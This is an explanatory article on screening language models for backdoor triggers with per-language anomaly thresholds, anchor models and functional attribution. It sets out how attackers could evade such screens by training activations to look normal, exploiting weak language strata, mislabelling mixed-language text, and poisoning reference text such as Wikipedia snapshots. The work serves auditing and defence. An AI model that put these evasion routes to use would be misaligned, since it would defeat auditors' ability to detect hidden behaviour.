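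One model promoted redistribution only when the user claimed a federal job and also asked for a policy position. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer, which each relate to one part of this trigger, both scored about three standard deviations above average. A backdoor that requires both Uyghur and a political topic might likewise raise the scores of political prompts in English, where the auditor has far more reference text. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a trigger that included a language.

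The results were weaker for censorship, which the researchers tested in models from Chinese companies. For Qwen 2.5 7B, sensitive political topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups. For DeepSeek 7B, the same topics ranked in the top 5% but outside the top ten, and held-out prompts about them scored only 0.9 to 1.8 standard deviations above average. In a control with two versions of Llama 2, these topics did not stand out. However, the anchor for Qwen was the company's own base model. If the base model already treated the topics unusually, the comparison would miss that part of the behaviour.

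A model trained from scratch in China may have no trusted related model to serve as an anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues still detected the triggers in two backdoored Qwen models when they used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor. But the triggers' scores fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and one of the rankings had no relevant group in its top ten.

They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. This moved prompts about Harry Potter from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time, rather than every time. The test covered one backdoor, and an attacker might accept occasional success. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

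### The anchor and small languages

The study provides little evidence about languages other than English. The researchers trained the anchor on WildChat, a multilingual collection of real chatbot conversations, without filtering it by language. But all 5,180 test prompts were in English, so they could not measure the residual for clean text in any other language.

WildChat may contain so little Somali that the anchor imitates the suspect poorly on Somali text, causing false alarms on clean prompts. For example, if one prompt in 5,000 is Somali, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two. Training on other languages might carry over to Somali, but nobody appears to have measured this.

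With little Somali in the training prompts, the auditor can't tell a backdoor from poor imitation. Adding more would reduce these false alarms, but it could also hide a language trigger, because every Somali prompt would train the anchor to imitate the suspect's backdoored activations. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the residual disappears if the hidden behaviour also occurs on inputs that are common in the training prompts.

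A separate residual threshold for Somali would not solve this. If the threshold comes from the suspect model's residuals on Somali text, and all that text activates the backdoor, large residuals count as normal and the screen again flags 1%.

The auditor could instead measure how large the Somali residual usually is for clean models. They would train copies of the same anchor to imitate several trusted models, using the same prompts each time, and record the average Somali residual for each. If those averages lie between 7 and 9 standard deviations above English, a value of 8 for the suspect is normal. If they lie between 1 and 2, the same value suggests that the suspect treats Somali unusually. Khilar's search for triggers in a model's weights also relied on a comparison with several clean models, but nobody seems to have used such a comparison to check a whole language.

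The ranking rule for texts would then apply to models, so a 5% false-alarm rate would require at least 19 clean models and a 1% rate at least 99. The amount of computation may be manageable, since all of Haselhorst and colleagues' experiments together took tens of hours of GPU time. Finding suitable models would be harder. The rule assumes that a suspect model, if clean, would be exchangeable with the clean reference models, but developers train their models on very different amounts of Somali. A clean model trained on an unusually large or small amount could stand out as sharply as one with a backdoor.

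## How could an attacker who knows the thresholds respond?

An attacker who knows the thresholds could plant a trigger in the stratum where the screen is weakest, or write triggered text so that the screen applies a higher threshold to it. The attacker could also tamper with the public text that the auditor uses as a reference. The auditor can counter each of these attacks, but usually needs more reference text or has to accept more false alarms. Nobody appears to have tried such attacks on a backdoor screen with separate thresholds, so the evidence comes from statistical theory, network security, image classifiers and studies of web text.

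### Choosing the weakest stratum

When reference samples are small, some thresholds will be far too high by chance. Suppose an auditor has 200 strata, each with 99 reference texts and a 1% target. By Bates and colleagues' formula, each stratum's true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. The chance that all 200 rates exceed x is therefore (1 − x)¹⁹⁸⁰⁰, and the lowest rate averages 1/19,801, or about 0.005%.

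If the invented language B were the stratum with the lowest rate, its threshold would be about 27.7 instead of 23, and the screen would catch about 3% of triggered texts instead of 37%.

An attacker can find this stratum only by knowing which reference texts the auditor used. If the sample is private, the attacker has to guess, and choosing at random among 200 strata that all behave like B would give an average detection rate of about 32%. For a one-off audit, the auditor can draw the sample after the developer has released the model, when it is too late to move the trigger.

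Keeping the sample secret makes the audit harder for outsiders to check. The auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the sample (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) before the audit and the sample afterwards, but must then draw a new sample for the next audit. Secrecy also protects less when there is little text to choose from. If a language's only online text is a New Testament with 260 chapters, an attacker can score every chapter and work out roughly where the threshold will fall.

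If a screen runs continuously, an attacker who learns which inputs it flags could gradually work out the thresholds. Regularly changing the sample used to set the thresholds makes this knowledge outdated. However, an auditor who divides 400 texts into four samples gets four unreliable thresholds instead of one fairly reliable one.

Larger samples help even if the attacker knows them, because they leave less to chance.

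| Reference texts per stratum | Lowest false-alarm rate among 200 strata, on average | Detection in B at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.005% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.10% | 14% |
| 999 | 0.35% | 24% |
| 9,999 | 0.75% | 33% |

Requiring at least 999 texts would remove most of the attacker's advantage, but only about a quarter of the language-script pairs in FineWeb2 have that many documents. The auditor would have to borrow thresholds for the remaining pairs or declare them unaudited.

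The auditor could also limit how high any threshold may go. With a limit of 25, the unlucky threshold in B would fall from 27.7 to 25, and detection would rise from 3% to 16%. But the limit would also cause more false alarms in languages whose clean text really does score high. If clean texts average 19 with a standard deviation of 3, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.3%. If they average 22, it rises to 16%, which brings back the main problem with a pooled threshold.

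Some strata are weak for reasons other than chance. If clean scores in another language had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 3, the auditor would catch the same trigger only 20% of the time, however many reference texts they had. An attacker with a copy of the model could discover this using any text in that language. The auditor can plant triggers to find such strata, then lower the thresholds there. In this example, restoring detection to 37% would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.4%.

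Research on office computers suggests that a well-informed attacker can still do worse against separate thresholds than against a single one. Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection*, recorded five weeks of network traffic from 350 computers in one company. They compared a single threshold for all the computers, one for each computer, and one for each of eight groups of computers. All three approaches aimed to flag the busiest 1% of 15-minute periods.

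They then simulated an attacker who had studied each computer's normal traffic and wanted a 90% chance of avoiding an alarm. With a single threshold, this attacker could hide about 310 extra connections per period on the median computer. Separate thresholds and the eight group thresholds each reduced this to about a third. The single threshold was too high for most computers because a few very busy ones had pushed it up.

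The median matters less to a backdoor attacker, who may need only one weak stratum. When Barman and colleagues added recorded traffic from the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, separate thresholds kept most false-alarm rates near 1%, but detection rates mostly ranged from 30% to 70% across computers. The researchers suggested that computers that detect an attack could warn the others. Similarly, an auditor who confirms a trigger in one language could look for its equivalent in others, although a backdoor may work in only one.

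### Mixed languages and unexpected scripts

Because the screen's threshold depends on a text's label, a wrong label can hide a trigger. In the invented example, the English threshold of 14.65 catches 75% of triggered English texts. If language identification labelled those texts as B and their scores stayed the same, B's threshold of 23 would catch only about one in 4,000.

Such errors also happen without an attacker. In an example from *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), an identifier labelled a line of informal English as Twi, a language of Ghana. *GlotLID* (2023), the paper that introduced the identifier used for FineWeb2, warns that an identifier may also mistake a language it doesn't cover for a close relative that it does. Covering more languages reduces this risk.

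Mixed text is even harder, and researchers continue to work on it in papers such as *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (2024) and *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026). The auditor can't treat mixing alone as suspicious, because many bilingual people do it every day. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) explains that they may write both languages in one script or use two. It cites a study of Hindi and English in which the choice of script could add emphasis or mark a borrowed word.

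One countermeasure is to divide a text wherever its language or script changes and judge each segment by the threshold for its own stratum. This prevents a few words in one language from deciding the threshold for the whole text. It has three costs:

- Language identification has less evidence to work with in a short segment.
- The auditor needs reference segments of similar length, because length can affect the score.
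- More segments mean more chances of a false alarm. If a text has ten segments and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole text is almost 10%.

To keep the false-positive rate for a ten-segment text at about 1%, the auditor would need a 0.1% target for each segment, which requires at least 999 reference segments per stratum. In B, detection for a single triggered segment would then fall from 37% to 14%.

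Running the segments through the model separately could also remove a trigger that consists of a mixture of languages, like the one in *CL-Attack*. The auditor should instead run the whole text once and read the activations at the end of each segment. But those activations also reflect the earlier segments, so single-language reference text may not be a fair comparison.

The auditor could give mixed text its own stratum. A single stratum for all mixtures would probably have widely spread scores and therefore a high threshold, which would make it attractive to an attacker. A separate stratum for each pair of 100 languages would require 4,950 strata and, at a 1% target, at least 490,000 reference texts. Clean examples are also scarce, partly because people who build web collections often discard sentences that aren't in the page's main language. Separate strata are therefore realistic only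 for common mixtures, such as Hindi and English written in Latin letters.

When a text's label is uncertain, the auditor can apply the strictest plausible threshold. If a text could be either English or B, the screen uses the English threshold of 14.65, so an attacker gains nothing by making the label uncertain. This causes more false alarms on clean text. If the identifier is unsure about 5% of clean B texts, the false-alarm rate for B rises from 1% to about 4.3%, because 67% of those uncertain texts exceed the English threshold.

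The list of plausible languages can usually be short. *ConLID* (2025) analysed the errors of an identifier that covers 2,099 languages and found that it confused most languages with fewer than ten others. It mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, spoken in Ecuador, for 15 different languages, though a few of them accounted for most of the errors. An attacker's text may cause different errors from ordinary text, so low-confidence labels still deserve review.

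An unexpected script is easier to notice, because software can recognise a script from its characters. If the auditor has no reference text for a language in that script, the screen should apply the strictest plausible threshold or send the text to a reviewer, rather than use the threshold for the language's usual script.

### Tampering with the reference text

An attacker who can add texts with high anomaly scores to a public collection can raise the thresholds that auditors compute from it. This takes fewer texts when the collection is small. At a 1% target, an attacker needs one high-scoring text to control the threshold in a sample of 99, ten in a sample of 999, and 100 in a sample of 9,999.

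A larger sample helps only if the attacker can't plant proportionally more texts. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026), a theoretical analysis of related methods, finds that contamination can shift a threshold by an amount that does not disappear as the sample grows.

Planted texts do less harm if they score low. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* gives a limit on the false-alarm rate when n₀ reference texts are clean and n₁ are not:

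false-alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F)

Here F is the average share of the unclean texts that score no higher than the threshold. If 50 of 10,000 texts are planted and all score above the threshold, F is 0 and the limit falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Detection in B would drop from 37% to about 28%. If 2,000 of the texts are planted and all score low, F is 1 and the limit rises only to 1.25%. An attacker could add to the reviewers' workload this way, but would need far more texts to have much effect.

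Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and small languages depend on it heavily. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined the periodic snapshots from which most users take Wikipedia's text. A harmful edit can remain in a snapshot even if editors soon remove it from the live site. Using past editing records, the paper estimated that an attacker could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these editions, 22 were easier to tamper with than the English one, mainly because their snapshots were taken at more predictable times.

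The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected blocks and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested that it take snapshots of articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted editors corrected it. On English Wikipedia, extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of harmful edits caught from 50% to 90%. The benefit would be smaller in languages with few moderators.

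An auditor can exclude short-lived Wikipedia edits by comparing two existing dated snapshots taken months apart and keeping only the passages that appear in both. Snapshots older than the suspect model are even safer, but they leave out recent subjects.

A hash can show whether a file has changed since someone recorded the hash, but not whether the original was clean. Rejecting files whose hashes don't match can also discard a lot of innocent material. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* tested this on a collection of 3.3 million web images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the original files, often because websites had resized or re-encoded them. For text, the auditor can avoid this by storing a complete copy instead of downloading the pages again.

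Removing the highest-scoring reference texts without checking them is a poor remedy. If the reference text is clean, discarding the top 1% and then setting a 1% threshold on the rest gives a false-alarm rate of about 2%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* instead recommends having a person inspect the highest-scoring examples, perhaps 50, and remove only confirmed outliers. This improved detection in the paper's experiments, but its analysis assumes that nobody planted the outliers deliberately. An auditor could read 50 texts in less than two hours but might not recognise a trigger that looks like an ordinary phrase.

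Another approach limits the influence of each text. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) divide the reference data into separate parts, set a threshold on each and combine the results by majority vote. They assign examples to parts by their content, so adding or removing one example affects only one part. Their method provably limits an attacker's influence and worked well on image classifiers.

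The auditor could divide the text by source and set a threshold from each. With five independent sources and 99 texts from each, the screen would flag an input that exceeded at least three of the five thresholds. An attacker who controlled one source could then change only one vote, however many texts they planted there. If all five sources had similar clean scores, an attacker who made one threshold infinite would lower the average false-alarm rate only from about 0.8% to 0.6%. But many small languages have little text beyond scripture and Wikipedia. These are too few sources for a majority vote, and their scores may be quite different.

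### Functional attribution

A developer can also train a model so that its activations look normal when it reads a trigger, which no choice of threshold can correct. Keenan and colleagues developed a detector called functional attribution that does not use activations. It measures whether the model's answer to an input depends on its weights in the same way as its answers to trusted texts:

1. Record the model's answers to the new input and to a set of trusted texts.
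2. Make 1,000 slightly altered versions of the model by repeatedly changing its weights in small, partly random steps.
3. For each version, measure how badly it predicts each of the original answers. This measure is called the loss.
4. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each trusted text, and average the correlations.

A low average suggests that the new input relies on something the trusted texts do not use. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor should behave this way because it has to work without disturbing the model's ordinary answers, and so should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect clean text. They confirmed this pattern in a small image classifier, but not in a language model.

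They compared functional attribution with four detectors based on activations. The table gives AUROC, and the models are versions of Gemma 2 2B unless otherwise noted.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger word, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed trigger word, 1,024 examples, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
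| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed trigger word, trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The improvement was largest for the software-engineer trigger. If clean and triggered scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.982 would mean catching about 74% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate. For the last row, the researchers had trained the model to evade the Mahalanobis distance, not functional attribution, so the perfect score doesn't show how functional attribution would perform against an attacker who had prepared for it.

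Functional attribution is much slower than an activation screen. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second with Gemma. At 26 seconds each, 10,000 texts would take three days. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only on inputs that an activation screen has flagged at a low threshold. But if a model has been trained to hide its activations, inputs containing its triggers might pass this screen. The auditor could reduce this risk by also testing a random sample of unflagged inputs.

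The method also needs trusted text. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes to the weights. The auditor must trust how the model processes these examples, not just its answers. If a language is itself the trigger, reference text in that language would make the backdoor look normal to this method too.

A few bad examples do less damage. In a test on an image classifier, putting the trigger into 5% of the trusted images reduced the averaging method's AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Keenan and colleagues did not repeat this test on language models.

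Keenan and colleagues also did not test whether clean text in an unfamiliar language looks anomalous to functional attribution. It might, because unfamiliar kinds of images formed clusters far from the ordinary ones in their image experiments. If so, an auditor would need trusted Somali text to judge Somali inputs, and probably a separate threshold for them. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on trusted examples, so a shortage of clean text would limit this detector too.
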